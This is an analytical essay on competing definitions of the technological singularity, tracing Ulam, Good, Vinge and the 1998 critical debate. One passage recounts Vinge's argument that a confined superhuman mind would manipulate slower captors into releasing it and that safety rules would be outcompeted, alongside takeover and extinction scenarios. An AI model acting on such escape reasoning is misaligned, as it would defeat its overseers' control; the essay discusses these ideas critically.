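# Definitions of the technological singularity and what they say about society and strategy

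## What a definition of the singularity has to say

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history that technology brings about. Writers have used the word since 1958 without agreeing on what changes at that point. In *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology and ways of life changing ever faster, which seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Half a century later, the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit, defined the Singularity on its website as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" (quoted in Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*).

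Ulam's sentence is only about human affairs and the institute's is only about superhuman minds, so a person could accept either and reject the other. A war with new weapons might end human affairs as Ulam knew them without any new kind of intellect. A laboratory might also build a superhuman mind, study it for a month and switch it off, leaving everyone else's life much as it was. A reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, lists several meanings. In one of them change merely becomes very fast, while in another people create a mind more intelligent than their own. Sandberg counts nine meanings and observes that many writers mix several of them, so much so that some critics would rather drop the word.

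### Two borrowed images

Mathematicians call a point singular when a function has no value there, or loses some good behaviour that it has elsewhere. The most important example for history is 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date. It equals 1/8 eight years before T, 1/4 four years before, 1/2 two years before, and 1 one year before. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit in before T, and at T itself the formula has no value because one cannot divide by zero. Steady doubling has no such date. Under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, the count becomes enormous but stays finite on every date.

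Applied to history, 1/(T − t) suggests that change can accelerate towards a definite date, which people could in principle calculate beforehand. The infinity at that date is misleading. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think infinite progress plausible, and he regrets that the word has led others to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. He quotes the researchers Johansen and Sornette, who treat an infinity in a model as an idealisation that points to a coming change of regime. The formula doesn't describe the new regime. A year after T, it equals −1, which has no clear meaning as a stock of technology.

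Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who did most to popularise the term, took from mathematics only the idea of a place "where some regularity property is lost", and added that nothing there need become infinite (Vinge 2005, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*). The absolute value of x has such a point at zero, where its graph turns a sharp corner but stays finite. In history, a singularity of this sort would be a date on which some long-standing trend stops holding. This is a modest claim, so historians could probably name several such dates already.

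Ulam's adjective "essential" also has a technical meaning. Near an essential singularity, a function has no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/x) grows without bound as x approaches zero from above, but tends to zero as x approaches zero from below. Ulam and von Neumann both knew this, but Ulam doesn't indicate that either man meant the word technically, and the everyday sense fits the sentence just as well.

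The other image comes from black holes, and writers on technology borrow two parts of it, the event horizon and the singularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the event horizon is a boundary from inside which no light or other signal can reach the outside. A black hole also generically contains a singularity, where the geometry of space and time breaks down. In a text reproduced in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* (2004), the institute said that people's models of the future fail once the future contains smarter minds, just as physicists' models fail at a black hole's singularity. An essay published by the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, uses the event horizon instead. The essay complains that people treat whatever lies decades ahead, past an "imagined event horizon", as "not just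 unknown, but unknowable".

Comparing the singularity to the centre of a black hole has different consequences from comparing it to the event horizon. At the centre, general relativity fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists in most fields take singular behaviour as a sign that their theory is deficient. Someone who took this comparison seriously would look for a better theory of societies that contain smarter minds. At the event horizon the theory still works, but signals from inside can't reach observers outside. A traveller notices nothing unusual as she crosses it. Outside observers will never see what happens to her next, but they can calculate much of it.

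So people may still be able to make predictions about a place that nobody can see into. Nobody receives signals from the future in any case, and people in 1900 had to infer what they could about 1950. A writer who uses the horizon comparison to argue that the future can't be predicted therefore needs a separate argument that inference fails too. The limit on forecasting also moves with the forecaster, as the horizon at sea moves with a ship, whereas a traveller who crosses an event horizon has crossed it for good. Someone in 2040 will know things about 2050 that no one knows now.

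Physicists agree that general relativity allows singularities but disagree widely over how to define one, so there is no settled definition to borrow from physics.

### Mechanism, prediction and society

A definition of the singularity is a definition by mechanism if it rests on the causal process of a machine designing a better machine. The terms related to this process are easy to confuse because people use "superintelligence", "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" almost interchangeably.

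Superintelligence is a level of ability. In a reference entry on the word, TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. "Smarter" might mean faster or better. *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog's copy of the Singularity Institute's introductory page, estimates that a mind could run at least a million times faster than a human brain, fitting a year of thinking into 31 seconds, but treats speed as less important than better thinking. Vinge (1993) makes the same point in *The Coming Technological Singularity* by asking whether a thousand years of dog life, lived by a dog's mind running at very high speed, would add up to a single human insight.

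In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that makes the next AI systems better, those systems do the same for their successors, and so on.

An intelligence explosion is one possible outcome of the repetition, and the one the statistician I. J. Good expected in 1965. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes AI systems that, past some threshold, would be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would leave human abilities far behind. Repetition alone doesn't guarantee this. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the machines keep improving forever but never gain more than 20 points. If every redesign instead adds the full 10 points, and the first takes a year and each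 later one takes half as long as the one before, the total passes any given number before the end of the second year. Physical limits would presumably stop this first, but the two cases show how much depends on the size and timing of the gains, which the sentence "a machine designs a better machine" doesn't specify.

Superintelligence could also arrive without rapid self-improvement, if human engineers built it directly or if people found ways to enhance their own brains. *What is the Singularity?* explicitly counts one mind well beyond the human range as a Singularity, even without such self-improvement.

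Definitions based on unpredictability describe a limit to what people today can know. The better machine matters here because nobody can foresee what it will design or do. Vinge wrote in 1993 of a point where "our models must be discarded". In his 2005 talk, he claimed only that the future would be less knowable than before. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, calls later events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". These claims differ greatly in strength, since people often plan with reduced knowledge but cannot plan for events they are unable to imagine. The usual argument for the strong version, as LessWrong explains it, is that predicting an agent requires being at least as smart as it is. That seems too strong, since a weak chess player cannot predict a champion's next move but can say with some confidence who will win.

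Writers shift from defining the singularity by its mechanism to defining it by its unpredictability without much notice. *What is the Singularity?* first defines it as the creation of smarter minds. Later, when discussing what "smarter than human" means, it says that according to "the basic definition" this is exactly where extrapolation breaks down. It supports this by noting that people in the 15th century could not have predicted the 20th, even though human brains stayed the same in between. But if five centuries of ordinary change are enough to make the future unpredictable, unpredictability can hardly be what sets smarter machines apart. The paper argues that the gap would be far larger, as large as the one that opened when modern humans appeared. That may be true, but it makes the difference one of degree, and the paper offers no way to measure it.

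Finally, a definition by social effect specifies what changes in work, power, institutions or ways of life. Ulam's sentence comes closest among those above, but he says only that human affairs "as we know them" stop, without specifying which affairs or for whom.

A definition that gives only the mechanism, such as "a machine designs a better machine", doesn't specify who owns the machine. It would be equally true if a company owned the machine and sold its designs, an army kept it secret, or a university published everything it produced. It also doesn't specify who loses work. The engineers who used to design such machines may lose their jobs, or they may spend their days choosing among the machine's proposals. Whether anyone outside their trade notices will depend on what the better machines do and what they cost. Somebody also has to decide whether to build the next machine, who may use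 it and who may switch it off, and the definition leaves open whether that is a board of directors, a parliament or the machine itself.

A writer needs further premises to get from the process to its effects on society. These concern ownership, law, prices, speed, and whether the machine does what people want. Good briefly included one, the condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge added a few more in 1993. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite. He also remarked that software for running meetings would, in politics, simply strengthen whoever makes the rules. But he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, and treated the loss of work as a symptom of its approach and the point about politics as an aside.

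### What hangs on the choice

Suppose a laboratory announces that its machine has designed a better one. Someone who defines the singularity by mechanism will want to inspect the laboratory to find out how much of the design was the machine's own work and whether the new machine makes a larger improvement in turn. Someone who defines it by social effect can ignore the laboratory and watch wages, ownership, courts and elections, possibly for a decade. Someone who defines it by unpredictability has to look at the record of forecasts, but that evidence is ambiguous, because a failed forecast may mean that the future has become unknowable or only that the forecaster was careless.

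The same event can count as a singularity under one definition and not under another. If ordinary technology overturned work and government without any superhuman mind, the change would fit Ulam's sentence. Vinge would exclude it, because without superhuman intellect he foresaw only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The date of the singularity also depends on the definition. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Anyone can check that forecast, given an agreed test for "greater than human". The Singularity Institute thought one such mind sufficient, so the event could in principle be dated to a single day. Social change can rarely be dated so precisely. In his 2005 talk, Vinge allowed for a "hard takeoff" of perhaps less than 100 hours, but also for a "soft takeoff" that lasts years, with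 people still arguing about when it began and ended. If the singularity is a limit to prediction that moves forward with the forecaster, it may never arrive. And if the comparison with an event horizon held, nobody could tell from the inside, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, no combination of local measurements can locate an event horizon. In that case, there would be little reason to believe either an announcement that the singularity had begun or a denial.

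A definition also has to say whether planning makes sense. Vinge wrote in 2007 that if events after the singularity are unimaginable, long-term thinking becomes impractical almost by definition. Yet in 1993 he had written that people are free to establish the initial conditions, and he had recommended particular lines of research. The two positions are compatible only if we can know something about what follows the singularity, because preferring one set of initial conditions to another means expecting it to turn out better. The Long Now Foundation's essay describes a different reaction, in which the mere prospect of a singularity turns haste from a vice into a virtue. But complete ignorance of what follows supports haste no more than it supports delay.

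A definition by mechanism describes a process that people can try to speed up, slow down or put under different control. It doesn't settle which of these they should do, and the history of the Singularity Institute shows how much the answers can differ. *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* describes a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". Under its later name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the same organisation gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe should such an event occur. Both texts describe nearly the same process, in which smart minds make smarter ones, so the difference in aims must come from a view of what the process would do to people and which outcomes they ought to want.

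## From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's essay, 1958 to 1993

### A remembered conversation

Ulam gave the singularity a few lines in a long tribute that is mostly about mathematics. Just before those lines, he recalled von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He then described a conversation about accelerating technology and "changes in the mode of human life". Ulam's closest example of the coming break is therefore a fading interest in science, a change in what people care about that needn't involve any machine.

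The remark describes a social effect but doesn't explain why technology speeds up, or how faster technology would stop human affairs from continuing. Von Neumann's career suggests at least two possible mechanisms. He chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He also began a theory of automata, and according to *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) he had shown by 1948 how a machine could make a copy of itself. Ulam's sentence would fit a story about nuclear war as well as one about self-reproducing machines.

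Ulam's sentence is also weaker evidence about von Neumann's views than later writers have assumed. Ulam doesn't date the conversation or say which of the two men used the word "singularity". Vinge credited the word to von Neumann, and in a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he took von Neumann to mean that the situation would become "unknowable". But Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue, which is a different claim, because people can know that something will end.

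Von Neumann seems to have had few doubts about prediction. Ulam says his friend's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were mostly right. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately.

### Good's argument, premise by premise

The mechanism came from I. J. Good. Alan Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records in a timeline of early arguments. Muehlhauser dates Good's first description of an intelligence explosion to 1959. The version that everyone quotes is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it has five steps:

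1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

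A book extract published by Gizmodo praises this as "a simple and elegant proof", which is too generous. Good doesn't say what the "even better machines" would be better than. The step works if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine themselves and could not have designed a better one. If its ability is 100, it can design a machine with an ability above 100, perhaps 105, because it is a better designer than they are. If the new machine is also a better designer than the old one, it can design one with an ability above 105, and so on. The gains might still dwindle, a possibility Good ignores when he writes "unquestionably".

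Good compares the machine with "any man", meaning one person, but computers are the work of teams. A machine could outdo each engineer in a firm and still design worse computers than the firm does. Good might reply that a machine that *far* surpasses each engineer would probably surpass the firm too. That is probably true, but his argument needs it as an extra premise.

Somebody would also have to build the machine's designs before they had any effect. Good considers one obstacle, from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He answers that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He doesn't say there how long the equipment would take to make or who would pay for it.

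The five steps start from a machine that already exists, so Good needed separate reasons for expecting one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a merely ordinary artificial mind would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He had made a similar guess in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he wrote that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more than one with that of a small lizard, but that matching the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. He had little evidence for these guesses. In a note at the end of the 1962 essay, an associate editor of the volume added that some scientific problems,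 such as psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

Quotations often drop the condition about docility. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) ends Good's passage with a full stop after "ever make", and so does organism.earth's quotation page, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Good also left out the condition when he repeated the claim about the last invention in his paper's conclusions.

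Omitting the condition makes the passage read like a promise, whereas Good's full sentence requires people to secure a cooperative machine before they can stop inventing. The condition is also odd. Good wanted the machine to tell people how to control it, so they would be relying on the advice of a machine they did not yet control. If it is docile enough to advise them honestly, they have already solved much of the problem, and if it isn't, they have especially little reason to trust its advice on control.

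### What Good expected of society

Good's 1965 paper is mainly about how a brain or a machine might store and recall meanings, and its remarks on society fill about a paragraph. Good had read an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", or a hundred thousand trillion pounds, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make the race redundant. It would create social problems that it might also be able to solve. He also wondered whether such a machine could feel pain, and whether people should dismantle it once it was obsolete.

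Good's uncertainty about the sign is hard to reconcile with the paper's first sentence, in which he says that human survival depends on building the machine early. If nobody knows whether the machine is worth plus or minus a megakeynes, hurrying is a gamble, and Good doesn't explain why waiting is riskier. He wrote in his conclusions that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but didn't elaborate.

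Good had imagined more of it three years earlier, in the 1962 essay. He expected overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient low-grade robots. He thought the machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, to make up for the problems their existence caused. He wanted there to be only one such "oracle" eventually, controlled by the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he thought the two machines would presumably decide to connect to each other, which he called a possible route to world government. His tone is playful, but he is proposing who should own the machine and theorizing about how the Cold War might end.

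None of these outcomes follows from the five steps. The unemployment depends on cheap robots and the overpopulation on medical progress. The merger of the American and Russian machines depends on both machines preferring union to rivalry, and on both governments allowing it. Good also used "explosive" in a fairly modest sense in 1962, to mean development far faster than in any science before. Science could speed up that much while humans stayed firmly in charge of it.

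Good's dates slipped quickly. In 1962 he guessed 1978. The 1965 paper has only "more probable than not" within the twentieth century.

### Vinge finds the word

Vinge says in the dictionary's entry that he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, where it occurred to him that things would be very different soon after anyone built a human-equivalent intelligence, because "the creative impetus would not be from us". In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he lists it as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *The Advent of Technological Singularity* dates the full phrase to 1988. The two accounts may not conflict, since Vinge was remembering a spoken remark, and the *Omni* passage reprinted in the dictionary has "singularity" without "technological".

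That passage already combines a cause with a limit on knowledge. Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as "impenetrable" as the centre of a black hole. His evidence was that science fiction writers like himself could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. This is good evidence that novelists were finding their work difficult, but deciding whether to fund a laboratory requires much less knowledge of the future than depicting a whole world with people in it.

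### The essay of 1993

Vinge had a larger audience in 1993. On 30 and 31 March, NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, for people interested in what NASA's *Vision-21* (1993) calls "speculative far-term concepts". Vinge gave *The Coming Technological Singularity* there as one of four invited keynote speakers. Later that year he published a slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*.

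Vinge lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about. A computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that one could reasonably call them superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Only the first is Good's machine. In the other three, humans are part or all of the superhuman intelligence. Vinge therefore uses "singularity" for a change that could leave either a society of rival machines or one of enhanced people and their unenhanced neighbours.

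Vinge also defines the singularity less consistently than his confident tone suggests. He first describes it as a point where people must discard their old models. He then calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and later says the essence is an "intellectual runaway". Suppose engineers build one superhuman mind, it never improves itself, and economists forecast its effects correctly. This would count as a singularity if the essence is superhumanity, but not if it is a runaway or a failure of models.

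Vinge doesn't discuss such cases because he expected everything to arrive together. He argued that animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress, including progress towards still more intelligent minds, and the result would be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. This is a reasonable argument that progress would get faster. Vinge also predicted that people's models would all fail, but he made this separate prediction look true by definition by including it in his description of the event.

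Vinge's other claims are plainly predictions. He gave a window of 2005 to 2030 so that nobody could accuse him of making a forecast whose date moves later as time passes, as AI enthusiasts' forecasts had done for thirty years. He also predicted rising unemployment, an ever faster spread of radical ideas, and the end of the "human era" shortly after the first superhuman mind. Each of these predictions could turn out false without affecting what "singularity" means.

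Vinge also described how the world would look if he were wrong. His date depended largely on computer hardware continuing to improve steadily. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, and most thought machines would catch up in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case hardware might be short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. There would be some very powerful machines but no runaway. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

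### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge argued that the singularity will happen if it can, even if every government understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". In his view, all advances in automation bring an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This is a good argument against a ban by one country. If France outlaws a kind of machine that its competitors want, the competitors will build it. The argument is much weaker against a ban that all the competitors adopt and can verify, which is the case Vinge claims to cover when he speaks of all the world's governments. He would have to show that cheating is easy to hide or that governments can't keep such agreements, and he does neither. The argument also assumes that an advance in automation keeps benefiting whoever makes it. But Vinge believed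 the final advance would escape its makers' control altogether, and a government that believed him would have little reason to want to make it first.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman devices so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argues that confinement would fail. He asks his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Ten years of planning for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters, and sooner or later the prisoner would offer some "helpful advice" that led to escape. Vinge also objects to building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than machines without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines without rules. Both this objection and his case against bans assume that competitors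 can't agree to hold back.

Good had mentioned that people might become redundant, but Vinge complained that he did not pursue the "most disturbing consequences" of his idea. Vinge argued that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is mostly fair, since Good's oracle answers to the United Nations and his robots take their orders from people. Vinge's own list of consequences is darker and includes human extinction, governments that decide they no longer need citizens, and a world that keeps minds of roughly human ability as components, some of them only for processing signals. Good did write that society would change unimaginably, but Vinge ends his quotation just before that sentence.

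### The case for amplification

Vinge argues that nobody can prevent or confine the singularity, but that people can still influence how it starts. He writes that even the largest avalanche begins with something small, though "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". He suggests intelligence amplification, which means using technology to raise human intelligence.

Vinge's main argument is that using computers to extend human intelligence is easier than building a mind from nothing, because in human beings the hardest development problems "have already been solved". He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Good had also expected close partnerships between people and computers, but only as a stage on the way to the ultraintelligent machine. Vinge thought these partnerships could themselves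 lead to superhuman intelligence.

Most of the projects Vinge recommends are modest, such as chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, programs that combine a machine's graphics with an artist's taste, portable access to computer networks, and decision software that the user can guide as well as consult. Others are stranger, such as experiments in which animal embryos develop with access to simulated neural structures, and direct links to the brain, which he notes would greatly help stroke patients even at 100 bits per second. He didn't want people to neglect AI research for these projects, and he expected each field to help the other.

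Vinge admitted that the projects' effect on safety was much less clear. He had hoped that amplification would be "clearly safer", but in the end he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might "give us more options". He thought that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He also argued that millions of years of evolution had taught humans to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one that grew out of "fang and talon". This argument favours AI over the amplification he recommended.

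### An unknowable future and a recommended course

Vinge sometimes claimed without qualification that models of the future must fail beyond the singularity. In a 1995 magazine interview that Elon University reproduces, he said that things beyond it are "completely unknowable". If that were literally true, he would have had no grounds for preferring intelligence amplification to AI.

But Vinge's essay makes several predictions about the world after the singularity. He says that it will have networks of extremely high capacity, that strongly superhuman minds will probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that parts of a self may be copied and merged. He expects that there would still be work for minds of human ability. He also describes the best outcome he can think of, in which humans become their own successors and treat those who remain unaltered kindly. Some of these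 predictions may be wrong, but Vinge would have had no reason to make them if he believed that world was completely unknowable. In 1998, one of the *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* pointed out that superhuman minds would still be unable to travel faster than light.

A weaker claim would make the essay consistent. On what happens a month or two after the event, Vinge says he has "only analogies to point to", but analogies still provide some knowledge, however poor. Someone who can't say what a successor society will be like may still think it more likely to be kind if it grows out of human beings than out of a weapons programme. That is enough to justify a preference about initial conditions, held with low confidence. Vinge's remark about having more options also supports this weaker claim, because it makes sense to keep options open when one expects to learn more. But options are useful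 only while someone can still choose among them. Since Vinge also calls the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", his account implies that nearly all the useful choices come before the event.

A second inconsistency is harder to remove. Vinge wants people to start things off in ways that are "less inimical" than others, which implies some standard of better and worse. Near the end he writes that the usual ideas of good and evil won't fit the new era, because they suppose separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly. He thinks "certain notions of ethics" would still apply, but his only example is that there may be rules for telling oneself from others by the bandwidth of the connection. Such a rule might settle where one mind ends and the next begins, but it wouldn't tell anyone in 1993 which ways of starting things off were less inimical.

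## The 1998 debate on whether an unknowable future can be planned for

Five years after Vinge's essay appeared, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get people to examine it closely. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test it. He invited 34 people, including Good and Drexler, to comment in writing. Thirteen did, but Good and Drexler did not. Vinge answered each commentator by name, and for two weeks in September 1998 anyone could continue the argument on the Extropians email list, whose members were mostly enthusiasts for radical technological progress. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) republished comments by eight of the thirteen.

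Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's. In the 1998 debate, he noticed that the commentators objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Most of the commentators accepted that such minds were possible, so they could ask what would follow if he was right about them.

### Three claims under one word

Bostrom separated three claims that he thought Vinge held together. Verticality is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast, so that a graph of progress against time looks almost vertical. Superintelligence is the claim that superhuman intelligence will come into existence. Unpredictability is the claim that people can't know what the world will be like afterwards. Bostrom stressed that this last claim is strong, because it means both that people know little about that world now and that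 "such knowledge cannot be had".

Bostrom then asked what to say if Verticality and Superintelligence turn out to be true but Unpredictability turns out to be false. Was there no singularity, or was there one and Vinge was wrong about its nature? He called this a purely verbal question, but wanted it answered so that people would stop talking past one another.

Mitchell Porter, another commentator, suggested sorting singularity scenarios in a matrix with one axis for each disputed assumption. Bostrom's three claims form the axes of a small matrix of this kind, and the other comments describe some of the scenarios in it.

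| Case | Verticality | Superintelligence | Unpredictability | Is it a singularity? | Are there grounds for steering it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's runaway, taken literally | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on any definition | No |
| Bostrom's question | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the definition leaves out Unpredictability | Yes, but mostly beforehand |
| Max More's "Surge", in which superhuman minds speed up the economy gradually | No | Yes | No | Only if Superintelligence is enough | Yes, before and during the change |
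| Alexander Chislenko's remark that most people already can't follow where civilisation is going | No | No | Yes, for most people | Only if Unpredictability is enough | Yes, for anyone with a better model |

Bostrom himself seems to have judged by speed whether something counted as a singularity. He thought that nanotechnology, building things molecule by molecule, wouldn't be a singularity without superintelligence, because the design work would take several years. By that standard, his test case is a singularity and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

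Vinge would probably also have called it one, for a different reason. In his reply, he reduced his idea to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called Verticality only a plausible side effect. On this reading, even More's Surge might qualify if people found the new kind of progress harder to understand than the old. The word would then cover both changes that parliaments could debate for thirty years and changes that are over in a month.

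### Why total ignorance leaves nothing to steer by

The "No" in the table's last column comes from an argument that Bostrom gave in a single sentence. It has these steps:

1. Nobody can know anything in advance about the world after the singularity.
2. So nobody can know how any present action would affect that world.
3. To prefer one action to another for the sake of that world, a person has to expect it to turn out better.
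4. So nobody has grounds, for the sake of that world, to prefer one present action to another, and there is no reason to try to make the singularity happen in a desirable way.

This rules out combining step 1 with advice on how to start the singularity, as Vinge sometimes seemed to do. It doesn't prove that Unpredictability is false, since the future might be unknowable and steering it hopeless.

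The argument only covers effects after the singularity. A government could still support people who lose their jobs before then, because it can foresee that part of the future.

Step 1 makes delay hard to justify. Someone who is happy with her life might want ten more years of it before everything changes, but she can't know whether ten years of the new world would be better, so she can't call the delay an improvement. She might follow a rule of never trading a tolerable present for a complete unknown. A man dying of an incurable disease might follow the opposite rule, and Unpredictability doesn't determine which of them is right. Their choices depend on their attitudes to risk and on how their lives are going now.

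Keeping options open is worthwhile only if people learn enough in the meantime to make up for the delay. Suppose a laboratory could build either of two machines. One would make the later world better by 10 units and the other would make it worse by 10, and nobody knows which is which. Picking one today has an expected value of zero. Suppose also that waiting a year loses 1 unit but allows a test that picks out the better machine 60% of the time. Following the test is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units, or 1 unit after subtracting the loss from waiting, so waiting is the better choice. If the test were right 55% of the time, waiting would be no better or worse than picking today. Under strict Unpredictability, no test can do better than chance, so waiting has an expected value of −1 unit.

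So partial ignorance has a different result from total ignorance. A test that is right 60% of the time is still worth waiting for, and if the stakes were 100 units instead of 10, a test that was right 51% of the time would be too. The laboratory can't count on waiting until after the singularity to choose, because whether anyone will still be able to choose then is itself a fact about the later world.

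In his comment, the Australian writer Damien Broderick passed on three kinds of singularity that Anders Sandberg had distinguished. Sandberg's later overview lists many more. In a Transcension, people become something completely different and unknowable. At an Inflexion Point, progress that has been speeding up along an S-shaped curve begins to slow down. A Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is a date beyond which people can't predict or understand much of what happens. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because discussions of it tend to stop at the remark that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer might stop at "It is the Will of God". He thought this encouraged "a feeling of helplessness". Hanson made the same complaint and added that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse what comes afterwards.

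Both men were reporting their impressions of conversations and offered no other evidence. Their complaint also differs from Bostrom's argument. If step 1 were true, helplessness would be a fairly accurate response, so besides pointing out that the belief discourages people, the critics had to show that something about the later world can be known.

### What could be known, and whether it helps

Vinge had compared people trying to understand their superhuman successors with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson objected that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because they rank a certain number of places below us. He argued that a mind that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to grasp the general nature of a more capable one, perhaps slowly. He rejected Vinge's image of an opaque wall across the future,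 writing that the view "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) argued in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* that even insects do better than the comparison suggests. Butterflies understand nothing of human society, but he pointed out that they avoid large animals, which roughly covers the human behaviour that matters to them. Lice and cockroaches have thrived among people on equally crude rules. These examples are a good reason to think crude predictions can be useful. But insects got their rules over many generations in which the ones with bad rules died, and people facing the first superhuman mind may not get many attempts.

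The physicist Michael Nielsen approached the problem through probability. To call an event predictable, he wrote, is to say that people can give its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Nobody could be certain of the result of the 1996 election between Clinton and Dole, but anyone who followed the news could give Clinton a very high chance. He thought that Vinge's conception needed three hypotheses to be true:

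- The Dominant AI Hypothesis: within a few decades, AI systems will come to dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- The Incomprehensibility Hypothesis: if that happens, people can't make predictions beyond that point.
- The Defeatist Hypothesis: new technology will make possible everything that physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict anything.

Nielsen doubted that machines would dominate every area, because very intelligent beings might not want to run everything, or might not be able to. He noted that Feynman never ran for President. If machines dominated only some areas, people would remain in charge of the others, and life there would be about as predictable as before.

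Nielsen argued against the other two hypotheses by pointing to limits that would bind any machine, such as the speed of light. Some limits that follow from known physics have not been noticed yet. In 1982, for example, two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Such limits are counterexamples to the claim that nobody can know *anything* about the later world. But Nielsen admitted that they were "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

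That admission matters a great deal for planning, because knowing the speed of light doesn't help a minister decide whether a company or a public agency should control a powerful machine. Bostrom's prediction that superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light has the same weakness. Even if he was right, the sphere would expand whichever laboratory had started it, so the prediction gives nobody a reason to prefer one laboratory to another.

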